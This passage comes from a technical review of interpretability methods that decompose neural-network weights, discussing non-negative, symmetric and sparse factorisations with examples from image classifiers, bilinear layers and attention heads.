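Weaker conditions can also make the factorisation unique. Each column of W is a non-negative combination of the write vectors, so it lies in the cone they span. That cone must itself lie in the non-negative region, where no vector has a negative entry. The factorisation is unique if only one cone with k edges contains every column and stays within this region. Donoho and Stodden proved a theorem of this kind in 2003. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) summarises the theorem's condition as requiring the cone of data points to surround an "ice-cream cone" within the non-negative region. Roughly, the data have to reach close enough to the edges of that region.

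Separability is a strong assumption for neural networks. It needs at least as many input coordinates as components, so it can't hold when a decomposition has more components than the matrix has columns, as superposition may require. Once there are as many components as outputs, NMF also always has the trivial exact solution U = I, in which each component is one row of W.

### A matrix that needs an extra component

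Forbidding subtraction can also increase the number of components. The 4 × 4 matrix with rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) has rank 3, because the fourth row equals the second plus the third minus the first. Three components reproduce it exactly if the one that reads the first row's inputs can subtract from the fourth output.

Without subtraction, the matrix needs four components. Consider the entries equal to 1 at positions (1,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,4), with the row given first. A non-negative component that contributed to two of them would also be positive where the row of each crosses the column of the other. For (1,1) and (2,3), one of these crossings is (1,3), where the matrix has a zero, so no component can contribute to both. The same argument rules out every other pair, so each of the four entries needs its own component. The smallest number of non-negative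 components that reproduce a matrix exactly is its non-negative rank, which is 4 here.

There are exactly two non-negative decompositions with four components, apart from rescaling and reordering. In one, each component reads two inputs and writes to a single output, and in the other, each reads a single input and writes to two outputs. Both are easier to describe than the three-component version, which uses subtraction, so having more components doesn't necessarily make a decomposition less interpretable. However, the constraint gives no reason to prefer one of the two descriptions, and if the network really computes the fourth output by subtraction, neither description shows this.

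### Weights with both signs

Trained weight matrices contain negative entries. If an input neuron's activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, its positive weights excite neurons in the next layer and its negative weights inhibit them. The most direct way to apply NMF without losing the negative entries is to split the matrix into W = W⁺ − W⁻ and factorise each part separately. W⁺ keeps the positive entries, W⁻ holds the absolute values of the negative ones, and both have zeros elsewhere.

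Splitting W into W⁺ and W⁻ preserves inhibition but separates it from excitation. For example, a component whose read and write vectors are both (1, −1) measures the difference between two inputs and pushes two outputs in opposite directions. Its matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, so W⁺ is the identity and W⁻ is the matrix that swaps the two inputs. Each needs two non-negative components, so the original component becomes four. Placing W⁺ and W⁻ side by side and factorising them together reduces this to two, because each component can then have separate lists of exciting and inhibiting inputs.

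The split also depends on the signs of the weights being meaningful. Coordinates in a language model's residual stream can usually be positive or negative. Flipping the sign of a coordinate, along with the signs of all the weights that read from or write to it, moves entries between W⁺ and W⁻ without changing what the network computes.

Semi-NMF, the second workaround, keeps only one of the factors non-negative. With non-negative read vectors and signed write vectors, a component can raise some outputs while lowering others, but it only adds up its inputs, so it can't measure a contrast such as brightness on the left minus brightness on the right. Making the write vectors non-negative instead allows contrasts in the input, but each component then pushes all its outputs in the same direction. Both versions keep inhibition inside the components, but the components can cancel each other again.

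Semi-NMF also allows more gauge freedom. With non-negative write vectors, for instance, it permits the earlier decomposition of the 2 × 2 identity that writes along (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it no longer selects the coordinate axes. It therefore needs another constraint. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies semi-NMF to activations and adds a penalty that encourages most of the non-negative coefficients to be zero.

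Dorrell and colleagues prove when a related method, also for activations, recovers the variables underlying the data. Their network reconstructs its data through a hidden layer with non-negative activations, with a penalty on large activations and weights. If the data are a linear mixture of the variables, each hidden unit represents at most one variable, and every variable has a unit that represents it, if and only if the variables' values are spread widely enough. With two variables, this roughly means that their joint values fill a rectangle, so that mixing the variables in one unit would make some activations negative or increase the penalty. If high values of both never occur together, one corner of the rectangle is missing and a mixed code may have a lower penalty. How much spread is enough depends partly on the angle between the directions along which the variables enter the data.

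Non-negative coefficients can also make one variable look like two. In a model of the retina, Dorrell and colleagues find that the most efficient code can split a single variable between neurons that respond to increases and neurons that respond to decreases. The code uses a single kind of neuron only if the variable is zero often enough. Two components that respond to opposite conditions may therefore be two halves of one signed feature.

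The third workaround is to factorise a quantity that is never negative, such as the squared weights or squared gradients. This discards the signs, so an excitatory connection looks the same as an inhibitory one of equal size.

### Factorising the weights of an image classifier

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues applied NMF to InceptionV1, a deep convolutional image classifier. They often worked with "expanded weights", which they obtained by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers and either ignoring the nonlinear functions between them or replacing those functions with linear ones. These weights approximate one neuron's effect on another several layers later.

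The main example is a group of six neurons that detect a boundary between fine texture (high frequency) and smooth areas (low frequency). NMF of the excitatory and inhibitory weights connecting these neurons to an earlier layer gave two components, one combining earlier neurons that respond to fine texture and the other combining those that respond to smooth areas. The six detectors could largely be understood as different spatial arrangements of these two components. A variant called one-sided NMF, used to reduce each neuron's many input channels to three colours, also revealed horizontal bands throughout the weights of the last convolutional layers.

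Boundary detectors, a second kind of neuron, show the limits of the approach. They respond to a change of texture in either direction because they combine detectors for both. A patch of fine texture excites one set of those detectors and inhibits the other, so the two effects largely cancel when the matrices are multiplied. Fine texture then appears to have hardly any influence in the expanded weights, although it has a strong influence in any particular image. NMF can't recover the cancelled effects. The basic method also has trouble with a boundary detector's direct inputs, because it puts the detectors for both directions into one component.

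Voss and colleagues also warn that the components no longer line up with the network's activation functions, and that factorising each neuron's weights separately gives every neuron its own set of components. Their examples, individual cases chosen to illustrate a technique, show that NMF can summarise some groups of neurons compactly. They don't show how much of the clarity comes from non-negativity, because NMF isn't compared with other factorisations.

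### Factorising the Fisher information

In 2023, Matena and Raffel, in *NPEFF*, factorised the Fisher information of each example. This matrix describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. Let g(y) be the gradient, with respect to all the weights, of the log-probability that the model assigns to the label y. The Fisher information F(x) is the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ over the labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If a small vector δ shifts the weights, the predictions for x change by about ½δᵀF(x)δ, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This quantity is never negative, so it is natural to divide it into parts that only add:

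F(x_i) ≈ Σ_c a_c(i)H_c, with a_c(i) ≥ 0.

Here a_c(i) is the strength of component c in example i. One version of the method keeps only the diagonal of F, whose entries are averaged squared gradients, which makes it ordinary NMF. The other requires H_c = h_c h_cᵀ. The entries of h_c can have either sign, but the quadratic form δᵀH_cδ = (h_cᵀδ)² can't be negative. As with L3D, the components are directions or regions in weight space and don't add up to the weights.

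Matena and Raffel used 256 or 512 components for two versions of the language model BERT and for an image classifier. Most components seemed to have an interpretable theme. One responded to pairs of questions that ask for the same thing in different cities, and another to striped animals of many kinds. To check that the components reflected the model's computation, they shifted the weights in a direction chosen to affect one component and not the others. For BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the median component's 128 strongest examples changed 7.6 times as much as random examples with the rank-one version, and 5.3 times as much with the diagonal version. For the image classifier, the ratios were 2.5 with the rank-one version and 4.8 with the diagonal version. The greater sensitivity of some examples to any change in the weights explained only part of the effect.

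Because h_c and −h_c give the same H_c, the factorisation doesn't determine which way to shift the weights. In this test, Matena and Raffel tried both directions and reported the one with the more selective effect.

They also tested a transformer compiled from a known program, which decides whether one simple statement about "all" or "some" things implies another. In a run with 32 components, 30 had top examples that all shared a concept used by the program, as did 92 in a run with 128. These are counts of components that matched a concept, not of the program's concepts that the method found. A more practical test on BERT gave modest results. Of 48 components that seemed to represent faulty reasoning, four raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point when the weights were shifted along them.

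The NPEFF paper compares its method with k-means clustering of activations, which uses different data as well as different constraints. The results suggest that per-example Fisher information is useful, but they don't show how much the non-negative coefficients contribute.

### Groups of neurons from activations

Shafran and colleagues apply semi-NMF to the activations inside a language model's MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. Let A have one row for each neuron and one column for each token of a text. They look for

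A ≈ Σ_c z_c y_cᵀ, with y_c ≥ 0.

The vector z_c specifies a group of neurons, with positive or negative weights, and y_c gives the strength of that group at every token. The factorisation depends on the chosen text because it is applied to activations. But it also connects directly to the weights, since multiplying z_c by the layer's second matrix gives the direction that the group adds to the layer's output.

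The fitting alternates between solving for the groups by least squares and updating their strengths with a multiplicative rule. At every step it keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each z_c (5% for GPT-2 Small). The method therefore combines non-negativity with sparse connections to neurons.

For the main experiments, Shafran and colleagues fitted 100 to 400 groups to 200 generated sentences about 20 concepts. A language model labelled each group from the tokens on which it was strongest, then wrote new sentences that did or did not express the label. More than three-quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the sentences that expressed their label. This result was comparable to that of large public sparse autoencoders and better than that of small autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences, though Shafran and colleagues report that training the small autoencoders was unstable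 with so little data.

Amplifying a group while the model generates text is a stronger test, because the factorisation doesn't optimise for it. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. Semi-NMF scored higher than the sparse autoencoders at every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations of neutral sentences from those of sentences that express the concept. The combined scores were still low, averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 across Llama's layers.

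The groups of neurons for the days of the week overlapped. When Shafran and colleagues amplified the neurons common to all seven groups in GPT-2 Large, the scores (logits) of all seven day names rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. The decreases come from the layer's output weights, which the method allows to be negative. This pattern fits the idea of additive parts, with a shared part for "day" and a smaller part for each particular day.

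Whether non-negativity produced these results is less clear. Keeping 10% of the entries in each group instead of 1% reduced the steering score at one Llama layer from 0.45 to 0.34, so the sparsity limit accounts for some of the performance. Shafran and colleagues left principal component analysis out of the steering comparison because earlier work had found it weaker than sparse autoencoders. They tested fewer than 500 groups, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

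### Square and hexagonal grids

A model from neuroscience isolates the effect of the constraint much better. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a hexagonal lattice. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) asked what a neuron would learn if its input came from place cells.

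They simulated an agent wandering around a square box covered by 625 place cells, all connected to one output neuron. The learning rule strengthened connections between cells that were active together while keeping the total size of the weights fixed. Such a rule finds the first principal component of the input, the weighted sum with the greatest variance. Dordek and colleagues ran about 1,500 simulations with unrestricted weights and with non-negative weights, and also computed the components directly. They scored each pattern by how well it matched itself after the rotations that preserve a hexagonal or a square lattice:

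| Weights | Hexagonal score, network | Hexagonal score, direct | Square score, network | Square score, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Non-negative | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Because the place cells cover the box evenly, each principal component is a sum of waves across the box, and a wave's contribution to the variance depends only on its wavelength. Waves of the same wavelength therefore contribute equally whatever their direction, which is another case of gauge freedom. In a square box, the available waves that contribute the most variance run at right angles to each other, so their combinations look square.

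A wave has negative parts, so a constant must be added to keep the weights non-negative. The constant uses up some of the fixed total but adds no variance, since the inputs average to zero. The best pattern is therefore the one whose constant takes up the smallest share of the total. Two equal waves at right angles reach a height of 2 and a depth of −2, whereas three equal waves at 60 degrees reach a height of 3 and a depth of only −1.5. For patterns made only of equal waves and a constant, the squared strength of the useful waves is 0.10 for the square pattern, 0.17 for a single wave (stripes) and 0.20 for the hexagonal pattern.

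Adding weaker waves to fill the troughs improves all of these. Dordek and colleagues found a hexagonal pattern that reaches 0.2558 and proved that stripes and squares can't exceed 0.25. The margin is only about 2%, and the calculation assumes a very large box and a sharp preference for one wavelength, but the hexagonal pattern emerged consistently in the simulations.

Non-negativity was not sufficient by itself, since no hexagons formed with ordinary place cells, whose activity doesn't average to zero. It also doesn't determine every detail of the code. Grid cells come in modules with different spacings, and Dorrell and colleagues find that non-negativity keeps two modules in separate neurons unless the lattice frequency of one is close to a whole multiple of the other's. In that case, neurons can mix the two patterns without negative activity.

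The model is a plausible but incomplete account of the brain. Most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, which gives the constraint a biological basis. But the model produces only two modules, while experiments have found at least five, and it predicts evenly distributed grid orientations rather than the observed peak at 7.5 degrees. It also leaves out the connections from grid cells to place cells.

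In the model of Dordek and colleagues, the non-negativity constraint acts on the neuron while it learns, so the hexagons are a property of the simulated system. A researcher who factorises a trained network instead imposes non-negativity afterwards, on weights that developed without it. The same calculation shows that, in that case, a regular and striking pattern can come from the constraint, even when the unrestricted components of the same data look quite different.

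## Symmetry, and its conflicts with low rank and non-negativity

A symmetric component has the form λvvᵀ. Its input and output directions are both v, and the number λ sets its strength and sign. Symmetry makes sense only for a square matrix whose rows and columns refer to the same coordinates, so a matrix from 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons can't be symmetric. Suitable matrices in a language model include the matrix Q in a bilinear layer, which holds the weights for pairs of input coordinates, and the matrix an attention head uses to score how relevant one token is to another. Requiring symmetry doesn't change the bilinear layer's output, but it can badly distort the attention head's scores.

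### When symmetry costs nothing

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T:

Q = S + T, with S = (Q + Qᵀ)/2 and T = (Q − Qᵀ)/2.

Since Tᵀ = −T, the number xᵀTx equals minus itself and must be zero. Therefore

xᵀQx = xᵀSx

for every input x, which is why only the symmetric part matters in a bilinear layer.

Of all the matrices that give the same function f(x) = xᵀQx, only one is symmetric, because f fixes each of its entries:

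S(i,j) = ½[f(e_i + e_j) − f(e_i) − f(e_j)],

where e_i is the input with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Two bilinear layers with different weights therefore have the same symmetric matrices if and only if they compute the same function.

By the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length one and real eigenvalues λ_i, so

xᵀSx = Σ_i λ_i(v_iᵀx)².

An eigenvector v_i with a positive eigenvalue raises the output when x has a large projection onto it, positive or negative, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers the output. Because the projection is squared, v_i and −v_i are the same component. If x is an image, v_i is also an image, with positive and negative regions. An input that matches only the positive or only the negative regions has a large effect, while one that matches both has little effect because their contributions cancel.

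The decomposition has no products between different eigenvectors, so their contributions add up. The singular values of S are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so by the Eckart–Young theorem the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues give the best rank-k approximation of S.

### One function under several constraints

The function 2x₁x₂ shows how symmetry interacts with the other constraints. Its simplest matrix has a 2 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, while its symmetric matrix has a 1 in each off-diagonal entry.

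| Constraint on the components | Decomposition of 2x₁x₂ | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Rank one | (x₁)(2x₂) | 1 |
| Rank one and symmetric | ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)² | 2 |
| Also non-negative read vectors, with signed coefficients | (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂² | 3 |
| Symmetric, with non-negative coefficients | None; the closest is ½(x₁ + x₂)² | – |

The two symmetric components in the second row come from the eigenvalues 1 and −1. Neither resembles the product on its own. For the input (1, 0), they give ½ and −½, which cancel, so ablating either one makes the output nonzero even though x₂ is 0.

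With non-negative read vectors, two components aren't enough. Both diagonal entries of S are zero, so the positive component λaaᵀ and the negative component −μbbᵀ would have to cancel on the diagonal, which requires λa₁² = μb₁² and λa₂² = μb₂². Since a and b have no negative entries, they would then be parallel, and the sum of the two components would have rank at most one, while S has rank two.

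Non-negative coefficients make an exact symmetric decomposition impossible, whatever the signs in the read vectors. A sum of squares with non-negative coefficients is never negative, but 2x₁x₂ is −2 for the input (1, −1). The closest such sum drops the component with the negative eigenvalue, which loses half of S's squared norm of 1² + (−1)² = 2. This approximation is also non-zero when only one of x₁ and x₂ is non-zero, although 2x₁x₂ is then zero. Non-negativity causes this failure only in combination with symmetry, since ordinary NMF represents the unsymmetrised matrix exactly with one component.

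Symmetry doesn't remove all the gauge freedom either. For any positive number s,

2x₁x₂ = ½(sx₁ + x₂/s)² − ½(sx₁ − x₂/s)².

The two read vectors are perpendicular only if s = 1, so the additional requirement that they be perpendicular selects the eigenvectors. The single product (x₁)(2x₂), by contrast, is unique up to order and scale, because polynomials factor uniquely. In this example, the unsymmetrised form is shorter and better determined than the symmetric one.

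The same conflict with low rank arises in every hidden unit of a bilinear layer. A unit computes one product,

(aᵀx)(bᵀx) = ¼((a + b)ᵀx)² − ¼((a − b)ᵀx)².

If a and b have length one and cosine similarity t, the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix are (1 + t)/2 and −(1 − t)/2. Symmetrising doubles the rank unless a and b are parallel.

### From an output direction to eigenvectors

A bilinear layer has one quadratic form for each output, and Pearce and colleagues combine them before looking for eigenvectors. They choose a meaningful direction u in the output, such as the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 3. The matrix for this direction is the weighted sum

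Q_u = Σ_i u(i) · ½(a_i b_iᵀ + b_i a_iᵀ),

where a_i and b_i are the read vectors of unit i. If another matrix P follows the layer, they first convert u into a direction in the hidden units by computing Pᵀu. The eigenvectors of Q_u then show which input directions raise or lower the output along u. All this uses only the weights, and keeping every eigenvector reproduces the original computation exactly.

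When no meaningful output direction is available, Pearce and colleagues flatten the layer's tensor into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and apply the SVD. In a digit classifier, the first output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a strong horizontal line, particularly 5.

### Bilinear image classifiers

The main image experiments used small networks with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Most of the leading eigenvectors looked like a whole digit or a characteristic stroke. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. Negative eigenvectors tended to detect features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On a similar dataset of clothing images, the eigenvectors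 detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

When *Weight-based Decomposition* kept only the ten eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit, in a network with 300 dimensions, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across networks that Pearce and colleagues trained from different starting points, and the first had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Later eigenvectors may be less similar, because small changes in the weights can mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close. For the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues show four leading positive eigenvalues between 0.10 and 0.14, so at least two are within about 0.015 of each other.

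The signs of the eigenvalues matter in practice. In one case, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least. A decomposition with only non-negative coefficients would leave out this suppression.

#### Regularisation

Without regularisation, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting and added random noise to the inputs during training. As they increased the noise, the eigenvectors looked more like digits. Accuracy was 97.6% without noise, rose to 98.1% at moderate levels and fell to 97.2% at the highest level, where the noise was about three times as strong as a typical digit.

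The main text states that noise also lowered the rank, but measurements in an appendix show the opposite. The appendix measures rank as (Σ|λ_i|)²/Σλ_i², which equals k if k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. Noise increased this number, although it also concentrated each eigenvector on fewer pixels. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvalues but changed the eigenvectors little. Lower rank and more readable components therefore came from different changes to training, which is a reason not to use rank as a measure of interpretability.

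#### A planted mechanism and an attack

In a public interpretability challenge with a known answer, a classifier had to output "true" if an image was similar to a particular picture of a 1, or to that picture with light and dark reversed. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector showed the target picture and was enough to do the task. The smaller components seemed to fit accidents of the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

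This is good evidence that the method can recover a mechanism from weights alone, but the task suits it unusually well. A squared component responds equally to a pattern and its negative, which is almost exactly what the task requires. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear, and the new network needed bias terms to learn the threshold for "true".

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build patterns that fool a classifier, without running it or training anything. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so they couldn't just add one to an image. They took ten leading eigenvectors v_j and used a pseudoinverse to find a pattern m_i with v_iᵀm_i = 1 and v_jᵀm_i = 0 for the other nine. Adding this pattern to images lowered accuracy more than adding the same pixel values in random order, and the network more often chose the intended wrong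 digit. In an unregularised network, they did this using only the rarely used pixels at the edge. The decomposition wasn't fitted to produce such attacks, so their success shows that the eigenvectors affect the output as expected. It doesn't show that people can interpret them, and the pattern built from an eigenvector for 3 doesn't look like a 3.

### Bilinear language models

In a language model, a layer's output directions have no ready-made labels. Pearce and colleagues used directions from sparse autoencoders trained on activations, so these results combine features learned from activations with connections between them computed from the weights.

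The paper's main example comes from a six-layer model of children's stories. One output feature, called "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A feature for negative sentiment, such as one that promotes "bad", affects both eigenvectors about equally, so by itself it has little effect on the output feature. When a negation feature is also present, the positive eigenvector dominates and the output feature becomes active. The output of these two eigenvectors correlated with the output feature's activation at 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the output feature was active.

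In Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, the authors describe this circuit as an AND operation, since it needs both negation and sentiment. This is the situation in the 2x₁x₂ example. A positive and a negative eigenvalue can always be combined into one product:

λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² − |λ₂|(v₂ᵀx)² = (pᵀx)(qᵀx), with p = √λ₁ v₁ + √|λ₂| v₂ and q = √λ₁ v₁ − √|λ₂| v₂.

The eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, so the cosine similarity of p and q is (0.62 − 0.66)/(0.62 + 0.66), or about −0.03, and the two vectors are almost perpendicular. Symmetry does not limit the network here, but it makes the explanation harder to read, because one product of two read vectors would describe the circuit more directly than two squares with opposite signs.

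Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear. They also studied output features more generally, in the same model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, its activation had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the output of a single eigenvector. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

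These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one comparison, training it for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its normalised reconstruction error fell from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation may therefore reflect a poorly trained autoencoder rather than a complicated computation in the weights, and this is hard to detect from the reconstruction error.

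Most existing language models aren't bilinear, but it may be possible to convert them. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from the gated layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change.

### Perpendicular eigenvectors and overlapping features

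Like the terms of an SVD, perpendicular eigenvectors can't match features that overlap, as features in superposition do. If a and b are the planted directions from the earlier example, at 0 and 45 degrees, the quadratic form (aᵀx)² + (bᵀx)² has that example's matrix, aaᵀ + bbᵀ, so its eigenvectors match neither a nor b.

This restriction applies separately to each output direction. If one output computes (aᵀx)² and another computes (bᵀx)², each output's matrix has rank one and its eigenvector is exactly a or b. Decomposing the sum of the two outputs mixes a and b again. The choice of output direction u can therefore determine whether the method finds the planted features, and Pearce and colleagues list needing good output directions as one of its main limitations. They also expect perpendicular eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest using a sparse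 dictionary instead.

Even a single eigenvector can combine unrelated features. Suppose an output should respond to two patterns p and q that never occur together. Then (pᵀx)(qᵀx) is zero for every input in the data, so

((p + q)ᵀx)² = (pᵀx)² + (qᵀx)²

on those inputs. A network can then use one squared component for both patterns, and low rank would hide the fact that there are two. *Weight-based Decomposition* gives a mild example, in which the positive and negative regions of one eigenvector show 1s with different slopes. Pearce and colleagues expect more of this mixing in language models, where most features are absent from any given input.

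### When symmetry removes direction

In an attention head, each token assigns a score to every token that it can draw information from. If the first token has the vector x and the second has y, the part of the score that depends on both is

xᵀMy, with M = W_qᵀW_k,

up to a constant factor. The query matrix W_q acts on the token doing the looking, and the key matrix W_k acts on the token it looks at. Because x and y are different vectors, the antisymmetric part of M no longer cancels.

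If the two coordinates of the 2 × 2 matrix with a 2 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere stand for "York" and "New", the score from "York" to "New" is 2 and the score from "New" to "York" is 0. The symmetric part gives a score of 1 in both directions. The antisymmetric part restores the difference by adding 1 to the first score and subtracting 1 from the second. It has no effect on the matrix's quadratic form, 2x₁x₂.

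Singular values don't reveal this direction either, because M and Mᵀ have the same ones. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) proves a similar limit for attention matrices, which hold the attention between tokens in a particular text rather than the model's weights. It shows that no measure that stays the same when the matrix is transposed can show which way information flows.

### Symmetry in trained attention heads

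Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, connect the symmetry of M to how a model is trained. When token j helps to predict token i, training adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to M. Encoder-only models such as BERT predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so each pair of tokens can contribute in both directions. Saponati and colleagues argue that the two contributions are roughly transposes of each other, which makes their sum nearly symmetric. Decoder-only models such as GPT predict each token only from earlier ones, so each pair contributes in only one direction.

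They compared the squared norms of the symmetric and antisymmetric parts in many pretrained models of text, images and sound. Encoder-only models were consistently more symmetric than decoder-only ones. The same difference developed in 12-layer models they trained from scratch.

Decoder-only models also scored higher on "directionality", by which Saponati and colleagues mean that more of M's columns than rows have unusually large norms. Directionality doesn't measure the antisymmetric part of M, and it depends on the coordinates, because rotating them can spread a large column over many others without changing how symmetric M is.

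They then initialized encoder-only models with a symmetric M in each layer. Training did not enforce this symmetry, and the models partly lost it.

| Training data | Final loss, 4 layers: ordinary / symmetric start | Final loss, 12 layers: ordinary / symmetric start |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 2.782 / 2.758 | 1.419 / 1.430 |
| Wikipedia | 0.984 / 0.812 | 0.256 / 0.247 |
| Red Pajama (mostly web text) | 1.106 / 0.907 | 0.297 / 0.274 |

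Five of the six models did better when M started out symmetric, though the improvements were smaller in the larger models. The experiment doesn't show that M should stay symmetric or that symmetric heads are easier to understand.

#### Later tests on decoder-only models

Decoder-only models also lean towards symmetry. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) measured the symmetric part's share of the squared norm of M in 9,512 heads from 14 such models. For random query and key matrices, the expected share is very slightly above one half. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads exceeded that share, and some were almost entirely symmetric. This is compatible with the comparison by Saponati and colleagues, because encoder-only models can be even more symmetric.

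O'Desky also proved that symmetrising a head normally doubles its rank. If W_q and W_k each produce n numbers and their 2n read vectors are linearly independent, M has rank n, but its symmetric part has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues. In GPT-2 Small, n = 64, so symmetrising a head gives 64 of each. Migliarini had earlier found many negative eigenvalues in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they explained why it suppressed certain tokens. O'Desky's theorem shows that an equal split follows from how heads are built, so we can't infer what a head has learned from the number of negative eigenvalues.

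The sizes of the eigenvalues are more informative. A component λvvᵀ contributes λ(vᵀx)(vᵀy) to the score, so a positive eigenvalue raises the score for pairs of tokens that point the same way along v, and a negative one raises it for pairs that point opposite ways. By O'Desky's measure, the positive eigenvalues dominated in 57% of heads and the negative ones in 14%, and the two were nearly balanced in the rest.

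Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, split the attention scores between tokens in GPT-2 Large into symmetric and antisymmetric parts while the model was running, then removed one part or the other from every head. Both parts were necessary, but the symmetric part mattered more. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 14.1 to 985 without the antisymmetric part and to 12,034 without the symmetric part.

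Removing the antisymmetric part does far more damage than one would expect from its norm. In the median head of the GPT-2 models, that norm was less than 0.7 times the norm of the symmetric part, so the antisymmetric part held less than a third of the total squared norm. Yet removing it from GPT-2 Large multiplied the perplexity by 70.

Jamil and Kapadia didn't retrain GPT-2 Large after the removal, so a model trained with symmetric heads might perform better. Another of their experiments, on a smaller model, shows how much training matters. They trained this model with a full antisymmetric part in its scores but only one adjustable number per token in place of the symmetric part. Removing the antisymmetric part then raised perplexity from 35 to 699, while removing the per-token numbers raised it only to 81. The model predicted text worse than a standard one of the same size, but it had learned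 to rely mainly on the antisymmetric part, which its design left unrestricted.

### Tied weights and other kinds of symmetry

Requiring M to be symmetric is a weaker constraint than using the same matrix for queries and keys. *NoiseFormer* (2026) uses attention with W_q = W_k, so M = W_qᵀW_q. This M is symmetric, but it also has no negative eigenvalues, because xᵀMx is the squared length of W_q x. A head with tied matrices can favour similar tokens, but it can't favour tokens that point in opposite directions along some v, as a head with a general symmetric M can. Tying the matrices therefore builds the earlier conflict with non-negative coefficients into the model itself.

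Even tied matrices don't guarantee symmetric scores in every model. Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. For two tokens at distance d, M becomes W_qᵀR_dW_k, where R_d is a rotation. If W_q and W_k are both the 2 × 2 identity and the rotation is 90 degrees, M is antisymmetric. O'Desky's symmetry figures for models with this encoding apply only at distance zero.

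An autoencoder is similarly tied if its decoder is the transpose of its encoder, so each dictionary entry reads and writes along the same direction. If the autoencoder was trained on activations, the tying is a property of the dictionary and doesn't mean the original network's weights are symmetric.

A symmetry of the loss is a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same, such as reordering hidden neurons. In an attention head without rotary encoding, replacing W_q with GW_q and W_k with (G⁻¹)ᵀW_k leaves M unchanged for any invertible matrix G. These symmetries are the gauge freedom described earlier, and they exist whether or not M is symmetric.

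Finally, a computation can be symmetric in that certain changes to its inputs don't affect its output, and limited rank can break this kind of symmetry. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) considers an attention head that compares points on a sphere, where the score should stay the same if both points rotate together. The ideal score is a sum over blocks of 3, 5, 7 and more directions, and the directions within each block are equally important. A head of rank 3, 8 or 15 can keep whole blocks. A head of rank 10 can keep only two of the seven directions in the third block, so some rotations change its scores. Those two directions look special because of the rank limit, although all seven are equally important to the task. The proof assumes that attention is spread widely over the tokens. When attention is concentrated on a few tokens, only experiments can show whether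 the best head breaks the symmetry.

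## Sparse connections: components that read from few inputs

An eigenvector of a bilinear layer usually puts some weight on every input coordinate. People can quickly understand such a vector if the inputs are pixels, but not if they are the 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers. Limiting the number of non-zero entries can make a component's connections few enough to list. If v_c has three non-zero entries and u_c has two, component c computes a weighted sum of three inputs and passes the result to two outputs, for a total of five connections.

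Limiting each component to a few inputs also restricts gauge freedom, because mixing two sparse components usually puts non-zero entries where there were zeros. But sparse factors are unique only under extra conditions, and even then only up to order and scale.

### How Sparse Weight Decomposition works

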